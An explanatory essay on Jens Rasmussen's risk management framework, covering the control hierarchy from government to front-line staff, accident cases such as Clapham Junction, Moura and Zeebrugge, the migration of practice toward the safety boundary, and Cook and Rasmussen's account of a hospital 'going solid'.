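# Rasmussen's Risk Management Framework: Why Organizations Move Toward Safety Boundaries, and What Delegation to AI Changes

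## What problem was Rasmussen trying to solve?

Rasmussen's risk management framework is a theory of how major accidents come about in organizations that run dangerous processes, such as chemical plants, ferries and nuclear reactors. Jens Rasmussen (1926–2018) was a Danish engineer who spent most of his career at Risø, the laboratory Denmark set up to research peaceful uses of nuclear energy. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), his best-known statement of the theory, starts from the fact that severe accidents kept happening despite engineers' efforts to make designs safer. Rasmussen thought no one had an adequate model of what causes these accidents. Most accident research looked for the person who made the mistake, but he thought it should look at how whole organizations adapt, over months and years, to pressure to save money and effort.

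The article became a standard reference in safety research. In *Human Factors Themes from the Legacy of Jens Rasmussen*, his former colleague Andersen reproduces a 2014 count of more than 1,100 citations. People still use the ideas. In April 2026, Danish and Nordic safety specialists held IDA's *HFES Nordic* symposium in Copenhagen for the centenary of Rasmussen's birth, with talks ranging from control rooms to underground hydrogen storage.

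### From instruments to operators

Rasmussen's background was in electronics. He joined Risø in 1956 and from 1962 to 1987 headed its Electronics Department, which supplied control equipment for other departments' experiments, as Rouse, Sheridan and Pejtersen recount in their memorial tribute for the US National Academy of Engineering. His early work was on hardware, particularly how likely the instruments meant to shut down a reactor were to fail when needed. In 1962 he and a colleague, P. Timmermann, showed that designers could make such a system extremely reliable by duplicating ordinary components, as long as maintenance crews met certain conditions on repair.

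The group then compared its results with the accident records, which were mostly about people. In *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, Rasmussen (1969) reviewed 29 serious accidents at nuclear facilities between 1959 and 1965. About three quarters began with an operator doing the wrong thing, but a simple slip, such as a hand on the wrong switch, mattered in only three of them. Most of the accidents started during unusual work, such as repairs or experiments. In nearly all of them, the operators could have made the right decision if they had known what state the plant was in.

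One finding in that review foreshadowed his later work. In roughly a third of the cases, somebody had not followed a prescribed procedure. Rasmussen attributed this to how such procedures are designed rather than to carelessness. Designers write them to guard against dangerous conditions that seldom occur, so they are slower than necessary on an ordinary day. Operators then "improve" them in ways that reduce the safety margin. He wanted plants to give operators better information before resorting to stricter supervision. Twenty-nine cases is a small sample, and he admitted that he could draw only very general conclusions from it, by subjective judgement.

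So the group went to watch operators at work. Vicente (2001), in *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979*, describes field studies of technicians tracing faults and of control-room staff in a conventional power plant, along with analyses of more than 645 reports of human error in nuclear power and aviation. The group concluded that a plant needs operators who can improvise, because designers cannot foresee every combination of faults and extra equipment for very rare ones may cost too much. But people who can improvise are also hard to predict. Rasmussen and a co-author called the human element "the imp of the system" in a 1976 report quoted by Kant (2016) in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*.

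### From operators to management and law

Operators work under conditions that other people set. Suppose a technician skips a test because the shift plan leaves no time for it. The planner had to fit the same work into fewer hours because managers had cut the budget. The managers were competing with other firms under rules that a regulator had written but might not enforce. Explaining the skipped test requires examining the decisions made at each of these levels. Rasmussen describes how the Risø group expanded its research in this way, from operators to the people who prepare their work, and then to errors in management's decisions. Finally, the group brought in legal experts because it had found that management's commitment to safety was a major problem, and society tries to influence that commitment through regulation.

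Other researchers were making the same shift. Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, in *'Remixing Rasmussen'*, connect it to a series of disasters, including the loss of the *Challenger* space shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986 and the capsizing of a car ferry off Zeebrugge in 1987. In 1988 Rasmussen took part in a World Bank workshop on risk management. In their summary, he and a co-author urged specialists in human error to work with people who study organizations and regulation.

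Each step up brought in another academic discipline. The group's combined models were very useful for designing tools for an individual operator or manager, but they did not form a model of the whole system. Rasmussen's explanation was that people adapt to whatever a safety expert changes, often in ways the expert did not predict. He cited findings that drivers compensated for anti-lock brakes and that something similar happened after road planners introduced separate bicycle paths. An improvement that works for one part in isolation may do little for the whole system once everyone has adjusted to it.

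A sociotechnical system is the set of people, organizations, rules and technology that jointly produce an outcome, and these parts have to be studied together. Rasmussen needed a way to describe such a system from the top down, and he found it in control engineering, the field where he had started.

### Safety as a control problem

In this framework, a hazard is a physical process that can injure people or damage property or the environment if nobody controls it. Examples are a tank of toxic gas and a loaded ferry in a swell. An accident is a loss of control over the hazard, and safety is the continuing work of preventing that loss. In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a book-length version of the theory, Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) call the moment of release, such as when the tank leaks, the "critical event". They leave out slow harms such as years of exposure to a chemical.

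Engineers distinguish two ways of controlling a process. One is to plan the actions in advance, as a homeowner does when setting a heating timer for the number of hours the house should need. If the night is colder than forecast, the house gets cold. The other is feedback control, which measures the result, compares it with the target and corrects the difference. A thermostat does this by measuring the temperature and turning the heating on or off to match the owner's setting, so nobody has to predict the weather. Rasmussen and Svedung draw the same distinction between an artillery shell, which the gunner cannot correct after firing, and a missile that tracks its target.

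Feedback works only if the heating is strong enough for the coldest night and the thermostat measures the right thing. If the thermostat is above a radiator, it lets the rest of the house stay cold. As Rasmussen puts it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." An organization's rule book and annual plan are like the timer, because they cope only with the disturbances that the people who wrote them foresaw. The equivalent of the thermostat would be managers and regulators who know how close the work is to its safe limits *now* and can act on what they know. Much of the framework is a way to check whether an organization's managers and regulators can do this.

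Hazardous industries also rely on defence in depth, the use of several independent barriers so that no single failure causes an accident. Nuclear engineers built it in from the beginning because they could not learn by trial and error. If three barriers each fail one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million.

But the calculation holds only while the barriers stay as reliable as the designers assumed. If one cut in the maintenance budget raises each barrier's failure rate to one in ten, the chance of losing all three rises a thousandfold, to one in a thousand. Rasmussen saw a similar pattern in the recent record. Most major accidents in large industrial systems appeared to him to have happened when organizations under heavy competitive pressure ran their plants outside the conditions the safety analysis had assumed.

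### The trouble with "human error"

Analysts usually studied work through task analysis. They broke a job into a sequence of acts, each of which a worker could perform correctly or incorrectly, and defined an error as a departure from the correct sequence. Accident investigators used much the same model in reverse, tracing the chain of events back to the act that went wrong.

Rasmussen objects that most work has no single correct sequence, because it always leaves some freedom of choice. An instruction to test a valve may leave open when to do it, what to do first and how long to wait for a steady reading. Whoever writes the instruction fills these gaps with what seems rational at a desk. The writer is also usually thinking about one task at a time, while the worker has several that interfere with each other.

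In practice, people never follow rules to the letter. Rasmussen's best evidence is the "work-to-rule" strike, in which civil servants put pressure on their employer by staying at work but doing only what the regulations require. This tactic works only because the regulations don't adequately describe the job. Even in nuclear control rooms, where procedures are among the strictest, field researchers repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, and the violations looked quite rational given the workload and the time available.

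After an accident, an investigator who compares what people did with what the rules required will always find a violation. Very likely the person was doing what everyone in the job did every day, including when nothing went wrong. The violation is therefore a poor explanation of why the accident happened that day, though it can still be used as grounds for punishment. For these reasons, Rasmussen was not surprised that accident reviews so often cited human error as a determining factor, in 70 to 80% of cases.

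Rasmussen presents the 70 to 80% figure as a common finding and cites no particular set of accidents for it, though his own count in 1969 was similar. The 1969 paper also cites a British reporting system that logged elementary faults during plant operation, including trivial ones. Only 10% of those faults were human. Rasmussen inferred that designers are worse at foreseeing human failures than technical ones, so human failures more often grow into serious accidents. That is plausible, and it fits his later point about investigators. Either way, the 70 to 80% partly reflects what designers foresaw and where investigators stopped looking, so it does not measure how often operators are to blame.

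An analyst can always trace a chain of causes further back. Rasmussen notes that where the analyst stops, and so what gets called the "root cause", depends on whether the aim is to understand behaviour, to punish someone or to improve the system. Calling an act an error also requires a standard to judge it by. Rasmussen preferred to describe an error as an "unsuccessful experiment with unacceptable consequences", a phrase that Le Coze (2015), in *Reflecting on Jens Rasmussen's legacy*, counts among Rasmussen's most useful. People learn to work well by trying things out, and colleagues call it skill when the trial succeeds.

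Rasmussen concluded that if an extra precaution had prevented the slip that set off an accident, another everyday variation in somebody's work would very likely have set it off later. This is hard to test because nobody can rerun the history of a plant, and his own survey of industries limits how widely the claim applies. He wrote that designers had made systems safer against train collisions, air crashes and hotel fires by studying the latest accident and fixing what it exposed. He also granted that task analysis works where the equipment tightly dictates what people do. He objected to using these methods outside such cases.

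### Four changes

Top-down rules may work well enough in a stable society, where the people who write them have time to learn what the job requires. Rasmussen believed that four changes had ended this stability.

The first was the speed of technical change. New equipment reached ships and factories faster than management could reorganize around it, and legislation adapted even more slowly. US regulators typically needed six to ten years to work out an adequate set of detailed rules, by which time the equipment might well have changed. Installations were also getting larger, which made their worst possible accidents more severe. A company whose accidents are small and frequent can count injuries to see whether its precautions work, but the operator of a nuclear plant has to show in advance that a disaster is extremely improbable.

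Computers and communications were also tying organizations more tightly together, so the effects of one decision could spread fast and far. Rasmussen's example was the turbulence on Wall Street in 1987, in which computerized trading had played a part. This tight coupling also prevents organizations from trying a change on a small scale first and watching what happens. Finally, aggressive competition pushed decision-makers to put short-term financial results and survival over safety and the environment. Rasmussen and Svedung recall that after the fire on the ferry *Scandinavian Star*, a marine safety official warned on television that safety at sea might decline because banks and investors were increasingly running the ships.

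These are illustrations, and Rasmussen offers no figures to show that competition was fiercer in 1997 than in 1967. He also assumes the stable past he compares it with more than he describes it. But his argument requires only that the work and the pressures on it change faster than anyone can rewrite the rules. Where they do, an organization that manages safety by rule book fails to respond to current conditions, just as a heater on a timer runs regardless of the temperature.

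Rasmussen responded with a framework that has two parts. The first is the control hierarchy, which describes who helps control a hazard, from government down to front-line work, and what information has to pass between them. The second is a model of migration, which describes how cost and workload pressures gradually push everyday practice toward the limit of safe operation.

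## How is safety controlled from government down to front-line work?

People at each level of Rasmussen's control hierarchy set limits for the level below, down to the staff who run the hazardous process. Those who set the limits rely on reports from below to learn whether the limits still suit the work. The first diagram in Rasmussen's 1997 article pairs each kind of instruction with the kind of report that should be sent back up.

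| Level | What people there decide | What they pass down | What should come back up to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | How much safety counts against jobs and trade | Laws | Safety reviews and accident analyses, along with public opinion |
| Regulators, industry associations and unions | What the law means for one kind of workplace | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company | How to meet the regulations with its own equipment and budget | Company policy | Operations reviews |
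| Management | Who does which job, when, and with what resources | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | How to do the job in today's conditions | Actions on the process | Observations and data |

No one in government could write instructions detailed enough for front-line work. A law leaves many ways to comply, and regulators choose among them. The company, its managers and its staff then make further choices, using local knowledge that the people above them lack. Conditions also keep changing, and Rasmussen draws four outside pressures beside the levels. From top to bottom, these are shifts in politics and public awareness, market conditions and financial pressure, changes in people's skills and education, and the fast pace of new technology.

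Rasmussen and Svedung illustrate the levels of control with a chemical plant that relies on several barriers to prevent a major release. Designers calculate how likely a release is, using assumptions such as how long a broken barrier may stay out of service. Regulators decide whether that risk is acceptable. Once they accept it, the assumptions become operating requirements. The company has to employ enough people, managers have to plan the tests, and staff have to test and repair each barrier in the time allowed. Staff send records of faults and repairs to managers, the company reviews whether the plant still meets the designers' assumptions, and regulators receive incident reports and the results of internal audits. A hierarchy has vertical integration when decisions at the top reach the work in this way and accurate information about the work reaches the top.

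A separate chart covers preventing needless shutdowns at the same plant, and most of the information in it is different. So a manager can have an excellent production record and know very little about the state of the barriers.

### A rule going down and a warning going up

Rasmussen and Svedung give an example of a rule set at a higher level that was not followed in practice, taken from the inquiry into the 1988 train crash at Clapham Junction in London. After anyone modified the signal wiring, three people were supposed to check it independently: the technician, the supervisor and the system engineer. But the railway was short of staff and the schedule was tight. The supervisor started helping with the physical work, and both the supervisor and the engineer stopped doing their independent checks. The technician was supposed to count the wires at the end as a separate check, but did it as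 part of the job instead.

Each of these changes made the work more efficient, but a manager who read the plan would still have counted three checks. If the checks are independent and each misses one fault in a hundred, dropping two of them makes a missed fault ten thousand times more likely. Most businesses would regard the duplicate checks as waste. Rasmussen and Svedung contrast this with research on US aircraft carriers, which are highly reliable and where crew members belong to several overlapping groups and monitor each other's work.

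Warnings can fail on their way up an organization, as they did at the Moura coal mine in Australia, which Andrew Hopkins studied. The company had contracted to supply a new power station from a fixed date. Managers generally believed that there was no significant risk of an explosion, and they tended to dismiss evidence to the contrary. They trusted what they had seen for themselves over what people told them, and what people told them over anything in writing. The mine's quality assurance system made this ranking official policy. Deputies wrote reports, but the managers above them gave these little attention because they expected to hear important news in person. Information also failed to travel down. Before the mine exploded, managers decided to seal a section earlier than planned, but nobody formally told the miners because the manager assumed that word had got around.

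Rasmussen and Svedung think managers miss warnings because of how experts normally read, not because they are bad managers. Experienced people look only for the information they need to choose between familiar options. They skip reports they don't think they need and overlook new facts in texts they believe they already know. If that is right, a company that responds to a missed warning by requiring more reports may make the next warning harder to find.

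### Why the levels lose touch

Even when everyone reads the reports, the levels change at different speeds. A rule that takes seven years to write may cover a machine that firms replaced after four. The reporting forms will still list the old machine's faults, so the regulator may be slow to learn that anything has changed.

Rasmussen's figure of six to ten years for a detailed US rule is fairly accurate. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the standards the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years, and more than seven years on average. Over a quarter took more than ten years, according to testimony before the Senate HELP Committee.

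The reasons have less to do with technology than Rasmussen's account suggests. Experts and officials told GAO about added procedural requirements, shifting priorities and strict review by the courts. OSHA's unfinished heat rule is a current example that doesn't involve new technology. The government's research institute for workplace safety has recommended such a rule since 1972 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). OSHA started the formal process in October 2021 and published a proposal in August 2024. The rule was still unfinished in mid-October 2026, according to *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026), and a bill to forbid it had passed a House committee in July.

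An upper level can lose track of the work just because it is slow, whatever happens at the levels below. GAO's comparison with mining suggests that regular inspections could help. Officials at the US mine safety agency said that writing rules was easier for them because their inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year and know the work. OSHA has to arrange time-consuming site visits to get the same knowledge.

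Rasmussen thought that researchers were badly placed to study how safety is controlled across these levels, because each level belonged to a different discipline. Lawyers and political scientists studied the government, psychologists studied the staff, and engineers studied the equipment. People who studied the upper levels usually sent questionnaires to many organizations across different industries and compared the statistics, without looking closely at what each organization did. A survey like that can establish how many companies hold monthly safety meetings, but not whether anyone at the meetings knows how long a relief valve may stay out of service.

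Rasmussen wanted "vertical" studies, which take one kind of hazard, such as ferries capsizing, and follow its control through every level up to legislation. He thought researchers needed such studies to compare what each decision-maker knows with what controlling the hazard requires. The team has to understand engineering, management and law, and its findings cover only one kind of hazard. Rasmussen complained that universities instead reward researchers for publishing many single-author papers in one discipline's journals. Surveys are better for finding out how common a practice is, but he was right that they cannot trace how control breaks down between two levels.

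### Questions for every controller

A controller is any person, body or machine, including an AI system, whose decisions help keep a hazardous process within safe limits. Many people are controllers without thinking of themselves that way, because their attention is on budgets, schedules and production. Analysts find them partly by plotting past accidents on the levels, in a diagram called an AcciMap. Rasmussen then asks the same questions about each one. Take a planner who schedules barrier tests at a chemical plant:

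- Who is the controller, and what do they control? The planner controls the timing of the tests but perhaps not the number of technicians.
- What are their objectives? The planner certainly has a target for labour hours. Someone also needs to have turned "operate safely" into a maximum number of weeks between tests.
- What can they observe? The planner needs to know which tests technicians actually did, and how close each barrier is to its limit.
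- Are they competent? This means knowing what happens if a test slips by a month, and also knowing what colleagues already understand, so as to judge what to tell them.
- Are they committed? Managers have to put enough money into maintenance, and something in the daily routine has to remind the planner that a scheduling decision is also a safety decision.

The answers for one controller depend on what the other controllers do. If a planner postpones a test by a week, the delay may be harmless when every other barrier works, but dangerous when a colleague in another department has just switched one off. The planner cannot judge this alone, so Rasmussen and Svedung also ask who communicates with whom.

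Even well-meaning managers find it difficult to commit to safety because of the time scales involved. Rasmussen and Svedung note that shareholders judge a company's managers on the annual report, a young chief executive plans a career a few years ahead, and corporate financial planning covers about ten years. The operators of a plant that could cause a disaster, however, have to keep major accidents 10,000 to 100,000 years apart. Rasmussen and Svedung find it unsurprising that managers neglect this longest time scale in a financial crisis.

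Rasmussen remarked that a control system performs no better than its measuring channel, which limits what a controller can observe. Suppose a company wants staff to complete 95% of barrier tests on time, and the log shows 95 out of every 100 as done. If technicians ticked off ten of those without doing them, the true figure is 85%. Managers who respond to every dip in the log will keep the logged figure at 95% and the true figure at 85%. Stricter or cleverer managers can also correct only the gap they see, so the ten-point error remains until someone improves the log.

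Managers also have to measure safety in the same terms as the objective. Rasmussen and Svedung argue that they should measure the remaining margin between how a plant is running and the conditions its designers assumed. That works only if the designers defined those conditions clearly. In other settings, people may disagree about what to measure. Occupational Health & Safety describes a July 2026 afternoon when Las Vegas reached 111°F and Orlando 97°F. The Heat Index, which combines temperature and humidity, put both cities at the same level of alarm. Wet bulb globe temperature, which also accounts for sun and wind, can rank the danger differently. An employer who has promised to protect workers from heat has to choose one of these measures to judge whether it is keeping that promise.

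### Detailed rules or broad objectives

Control engineers call a heating timer "open-loop" control and a thermostat "closed-loop" control. Rasmussen applied the distinction to regulation. A detailed rule, such as a required height for guard rails, is open-loop control. A regulator can instead set an objective and let employers decide how to meet it.

His example is the "general duty clause" in US law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to kill or seriously harm their employees. According to GAO, the clause is part of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the same law under which OSHA writes its detailed rules, so Rasmussen can't be quite right that the clause was introduced because rule-making was slow and technology was changing fast. Slow rule-making does help explain why OSHA relies on the clause. In 2009, for example, the agency used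 it to cite a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death, and it now uses it for heat hazards.

Letting companies work out the details of safety rules is attractive because the people who write the details know the work and can change them when the work changes. According to Rasmussen and Svedung, this succeeds only if companies actually use their freedom to develop a method, and if that method is effective, reflects good industry practice, fits the way the company produces things, and is one the company accepts more readily than an outside rule.

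In practice, they report, many companies found the broad duty unsettling because they could not tell what would satisfy it. Some turned this objective back into detailed rules of their own and ended up with more rules than before. Companies also brought in lawyers and public relations staff to handle the information they now had to disclose, and fear of lawsuits distorted how they spent money on safety.

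The General Duty Clause is also difficult to enforce. Each time OSHA uses it, the agency must prove that the employer left workers exposed to a hazard, that the hazard was recognized, that it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that there was a feasible way to remove or reduce it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A specific heat rule would make employers' obligations much clearer. The scope of the duty can also change. In July 2025, OSHA proposed limiting it for inherently risky professional activities (*Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause*, 2025).

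Rasmussen clearly preferred objectives to detailed rules, but he saw that inspectors need more information to enforce them. An inspector can check a guard rail with a tape measure, but checking whether a company is controlling its hazards requires knowing what method the company chose and whether it is working. Governments that adopted broad duties therefore usually required companies to document their methods and show them to the regulator, local officials and workers. Rasmussen also expected safety to become so much a part of ordinary management that a separate safety department would be obsolete. Safety decisions would then rest with people who understand the work but also have production targets to meet. A broad duty without good reporting from below may well be worse than a clumsy rule, because a company can fail at it for years before anyone outside notices.

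### Three classes of hazard

What counts as good information depends on the hazard. Rasmussen sorts hazards into three classes by how often accidents happen and how much harm each one does. When he plots frequency against harm on logarithmic scales, the accidents that a mature society accepts fall roughly on a line sloping down at 45 degrees. Frequency multiplied by harm therefore stays about constant, so people accept an accident that does ten times as much harm only if it happens about a tenth as often.

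Frequent, small accidents, such as falls and cuts on construction sites, come from many unrelated sources, but there are enough of them for a company to look for patterns and remove the causes. Where the site changes daily, Rasmussen and Svedung recommend a Japanese practice in which the crew meets before work to predict what could go wrong.

Hotel fires, train collisions and air crashes are rarer and more serious, and each usually involves a hazard that engineers understand. Rasmussen granted that learning from the latest accident has worked well for accidents of this kind. But this approach depends on the next accident resembling the last one, and on the public tolerating the accidents that provide the lessons.

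In the third class, which includes nuclear meltdowns and runaway reactions in chemical plants, accidents are far too rare for managers to learn the risk from experience. If society accepts one major accident per plant every 10,000 years, a plant that meets this standard has a 99.7% chance of running for 30 years without one, and a plant ten times as dangerous has a 97% chance. Thirty years without a major accident are therefore almost no evidence of which kind of plant a manager has. Designers have to calculate the risk in advance from the failure rates of individual barriers, and operators have to keep checking that the barriers perform as the calculation assumed.

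Those calculations are less reliable than they look. Rasmussen and Svedung describe an exercise in which several European institutes carried out such an analysis independently. Their answers differed by orders of magnitude, mainly because they modelled human behaviour differently. The two authors sensibly respond that once a plant is running, managers can measure how staff behave, so nobody needs to predict it. On this view, the analysis is more useful as a list of conditions to monitor, such as repair times and test intervals, than as a single number for overall risk.

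Most workplaces have more than one class of hazard. A nuclear plant, for example, has to prevent slips on the stairs as well as reactor accidents. Preventing slips will lower its injury count even if the reactor's barriers are deteriorating. Rasmussen wanted everyone from the regulator to the shift supervisor to agree on which hazards a site has, because a report designed for one class can be nearly useless for another.

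### Conflicts in shipping

Rasmussen's map of the shipping industry applies this to one hazard, the loss of large tankers and vehicle ferries. Several bodies are supposed to restrain a shipowner. Legislators write the law and national administrations enforce it. Underwriters insure the ship, and classification societies, private organizations, certify that it meets technical standards. The map lists twelve points where these arrangements were failing. Its sources include a 1992 Shell study of tanker standards and investigations of the *Estonia*, a ferry that capsized in the Baltic in 1994.

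The problems near the top began with economic pressure. The shipping market was depressed in the 1980s, and competition made underwriters and national administrations ineffective at controlling safety, presumably because any that made strict demands risked losing an owner's business to a more lenient rival. Owners also influenced the classification societies, and the two cooperated without adequately informing legislators. In terms of the controller questions, the insurers and classifiers had a commitment problem, and the legislators could not observe what was happening. The legislators' way of writing laws was also too slow to keep up with technical change.

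At the lower levels, the problems were mostly with competence and communication. Classification societies passed too little information to designers, who relied on established practice when ships were changing too fast for it to be a safe guide. Shipyards received poor specifications, also relied on established practice, and had questionable quality control. The captain got inadequate guidance on how the new ship would behave and had to learn by sailing it, which was dangerous because the ship could capsize in an unfamiliar way.

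The map consists of twelve one-line judgements and does not show how common or serious each problem was. Rasmussen also drew it from accidents, so it does not show how many ships sailed safely under the same conditions. Still, the map helps explain why a stricter law by itself would have done little. Legislators would still have been poorly informed, and the bodies checking the ships would still have been competing for the owners' business. A study of captains or legislators alone would probably miss this.

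## Why does everyday practice move toward the safety boundary?

The commercial pressure that weakened safety in shipping affects most organizations that do dangerous work. Rasmussen meant his model of migration to explain how reasonable decisions made under that pressure could bring a whole organization close to an accident.

### Three boundaries and two gradients

A diagram in Rasmussen's 1997 article shows the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three sides. Past the first side, the work costs more than the organization can afford. Past the second, it demands more than the staff can bear. Past the third, the safety boundary, it produces accidents.

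For example, a chemical plant's night shift might have to test twenty safety valves. The plant would lose money if it staffed the shift with ten technicians, while two could not finish the tests or would soon resign. Four might be affordable and have a manageable workload, but if they rushed the tests and missed a stuck valve, the plant would lose some of its protection. Many arrangements are workable within these limits, and the technicians choose among them through what Rasmussen calls an adaptive search, guided by workload, cost, the risk of failure and the "joy of exploration".

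They keep searching because conditions change from day to day. A colleague is ill or an urgent repair interrupts the round, so they test the valves in a different order or share a job that one person usually does. Rasmussen compares these small variations to "Brownian movements", the erratic motion of molecules in a gas. The variations have no direction, so without other influences practice would wander inside the three boundaries.

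Two gradients push everyday practice toward the safety boundary. The cost gradient is the steady pressure, mainly from management and markets, toward cheaper ways of working. The effort gradient is the pressure toward easier ways of working, which people discover for themselves as they try things out.

Suppose the technicians normally wait five minutes at each valve for a steady reading. One night they happen to wait ten, and another night three. The longer wait adds 100 minutes to the round and the shorter one saves 40. On almost any night, both give the same results as before, so the technicians forget about the longer wait and keep the shorter one. The next variation starts from three minutes, so the wait can keep getting shorter without anyone wanting a less reliable test.

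The cost gradient pushes practice away from economic failure, and the effort gradient pushes it away from overload. In the diagram, the two add up to movement toward the safety boundary. They sometimes conflict, as when cutting a shift from four people to three saves money but makes the work harder. But dropping a check that hardly ever finds anything saves both money and effort, which is one reason to expect precautions to go first.

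Some changes are cheaper, easier and safer, such as a valve with a clearer indicator. An organization that keeps finding improvements like this can save money without moving toward the safety boundary. Rasmussen does not discuss how common such improvements are. He concludes only that the two gradients will "very likely" produce a systematic migration, and his argument seems strongest where people have already made the easy improvements and are still under pressure to save.

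According to Rasmussen, crossing the boundary causes an accident only if the crossing is irreversible. A driver who takes a bend too fast and feels the tyres slip may be able to slow down in time, and will then know more about the limit. A crew that sails an unstable ship may not be able to correct the mistake in time.

The theory also applies to organizations that do not have to make a profit. In safety slides from 2024, Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US physics laboratory, labels the three boundaries as failure to deliver the mission, exceeding the available resources, and unacceptable safety performance, and describes mission success as an "acute" motivator. Migration is still a standard idea in the field. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, a 2025 survey, attributes it to people continually pursuing efficiency by minimizing their own effort and the organization's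 costs.

### Many people moving at once

The night shift is one of many groups whose practice is changing. In his chart of the 1987 capsizing off Zeebrugge, Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions about the ship's design, the harbours, cargo, passengers, scheduling and operation. The ship was less stable because the shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, and there were too many passengers. Meanwhile, operations managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to change its docking procedure, and were putting the crew under time pressure.

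Each of these decision-makers was trying to be cost-effective, and none of them could easily see what the others were doing. A hurried departure is less dangerous in a stable ship, so how much the crew could safely hurry depended partly on how other people had loaded the ship. A crew can therefore get closer to the safety boundary without changing what it does.

Rasmussen writes that court reports on four disasters demonstrate this kind of migration: Zeebrugge, the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, and Chernobyl. He denies that these accidents were coincidences of independent failures. They are persuasive illustrations, but because all four ended in accidents, they don't show how many organizations under similar pressure stopped short of the boundary.

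An organization can push back with measures such as a safety campaign. Rasmussen calls this opposing pressure a counter gradient. In his diagram, it creates a perceived boundary inside the real one, with a margin for error between them. But he warns that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end", because a campaign works only as long as it keeps up the pressure. The demand to save money is constant, so managers who end a campaign because accidents have become rare may soon lose what it gained.

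### The operating point and its margin

*Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a Surfing Complexity blog post on the theory, notes that the diagram appears to treat a system's state as a point in a space. Rasmussen himself drew a comparison with thermodynamics. He wanted to describe work as physicists can describe a gas, by its boundary conditions and gradients, without following each molecule.

In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) adapted Rasmussen's framework to hospitals. An organization's operating point is where its current practice lies relative to its economic, workload and safety limits. This point moves continuously, and Cook and Rasmussen call an organization stable when the movements are small and, over time, random.

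Nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary is, because only an accident reveals it unambiguously. Organizations therefore set a limit meant to lie safely inside it, which Cook and Rasmussen call the marginal boundary. For example, a hospital might require a minimum number of nurses per intensive care patient. Staff who knowingly go below that number break a social norm of the organization. If they do so by mistake, they correct it as soon as they notice and often call the episode a near miss.

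Cook and Rasmussen observe that organizations often operate close to the marginal boundary because costs and workload are lowest there. A hospital with twice the required number of nurses would be further from an accident, but it would struggle to sustain the expense while nothing went wrong.

Its distance from the boundary is only part of what makes an organization safe. It also matters how suddenly practice can change. Cook and Rasmussen describe three kinds of system:

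- A stable low-risk system operates far from the safety boundary and moves in small steps.
- A stable high-risk system operates near the marginal boundary but also moves in small steps, so it mostly stays inside.
- An unstable system makes large, sudden shifts that can take it from low risk to high risk.

A well-run intensive care unit may be closer to the boundary than a quiet ward and still be reasonably safe, as long as its staff keep the movements of its operating point small. To do that, they need to know where the operating point is. Cook and Rasmussen associate this with "high reliability" organizations, in fields such as US commercial aviation and nuclear power, where people develop an accurate and shared understanding of it. These organizations also have relatively fixed marginal boundaries, and when they have accidents, the staff have often anticipated them. In low-reliability organizations,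 people disagree about how close they are to the limit, and an accident often astonishes them.

### How the margin creeps outward

An organization sets its own marginal boundary, so the boundary can move. According to Cook and Rasmussen, a painful and well-publicized accident usually moves it inward in one step. During a long period without accidents, it tends to creep outward because the cost and effort gradients lead people to test whether the limit is necessary.

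Suppose a hospital requires one nurse for every two intensive care patients. One night a nurse is ill, so each of the others looks after three. The same thing happens the next month, and both times all the patients do well. Managers start to plan shifts with three patients per nurse as the normal limit. The next time a nurse is ill, each of the others has four. Cook and Rasmussen call the excursions beyond the limit "flirting with the margin". When they cause no accident, the organization can end up working regularly in what used to be its reserve.

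The Flight Safety Foundation gives the example of Continental Express Flight 2574, which crashed in Texas in 1991, killing everyone on board. At the change of shift, the outgoing maintenance crew had not told the incoming crew that 47 screws still had to go back into the horizontal stabilizer, part of the aircraft's tail. The airline had safe procedures for handing over work, but slack handovers had become the norm. Immediately after the crash, the airline tried to return to its original standard. The Foundation adds that organizations generally move away from the standard again in time, even after an accident.

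This pattern makes it hard to judge an organization's safety by its record. A hospital that has gone ten years without an accident may have kept a wide safety margin, or it may have gradually used that margin up. People can also treat each year without an accident as a reason to loosen the limit a little more.

Safety improvements can disappear in the same way. Cook and Rasmussen argued that if information technology moved the safety boundary outward, as many people then expected, hospitals might let their own limits creep outward too and use up the gain. They quote a "law of stretched systems", which they credit to Hirschhorn: "every system always operates at its capacity". If a new monitor lets one nurse safely watch three patients instead of two, managers may assign three to each nurse. The hospital then treats more patients, but they are about as close to harm as before.

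### "Going solid" in a hospital

"Going solid" is nuclear power slang for a steam boiler filling completely with water. The boiler is manageable while it also contains steam, which compresses easily. Once it is full of water, which hardly compresses, even a small disturbance can change the pressure sharply, and the boiler suddenly becomes dangerous and difficult to control. Cook and Rasmussen saw something similar in hospitals when every bed was full.

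Their main case comes from a large hospital in a major US city. Near the end of a routine operation on patient A, a nurse called the recovery room to arrange a transfer, but it was full. Patient B was in one of the recovery places and should have gone straight from surgery to intensive care, but there was no bed there either. Patient C had the intensive care bed and was well enough to move to an ordinary ward. Patient D was still in the ward bed C needed, ready to go home and waiting for a relative to collect him.

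So a relative's late arrival kept a surgical patient in the operating room. One empty ward bed would have prevented this, because C could have moved into it, B into C's place, and A into B's. Hospital departments normally absorb each other's difficulties this way. When intensive care is full, for example, the emergency room can keep a very sick patient for a while. Engineers call such a system loosely coupled, meaning that events in one part have only a limited effect on the others. Once every department is full, the system is tightly coupled, and a small event in one department can disrupt many others.

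The hospital stayed solid for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators tried to match the expected end of each operation with another patient's expected discharge. Senior managers began taking part in moment-to-moment decisions about beds and transfers, and the hospital created a new nursing post to manage beds centrally. Cook and Rasmussen point out that this involvement adds to the pressure on departments, as managers ask them for more and more information about their patients.

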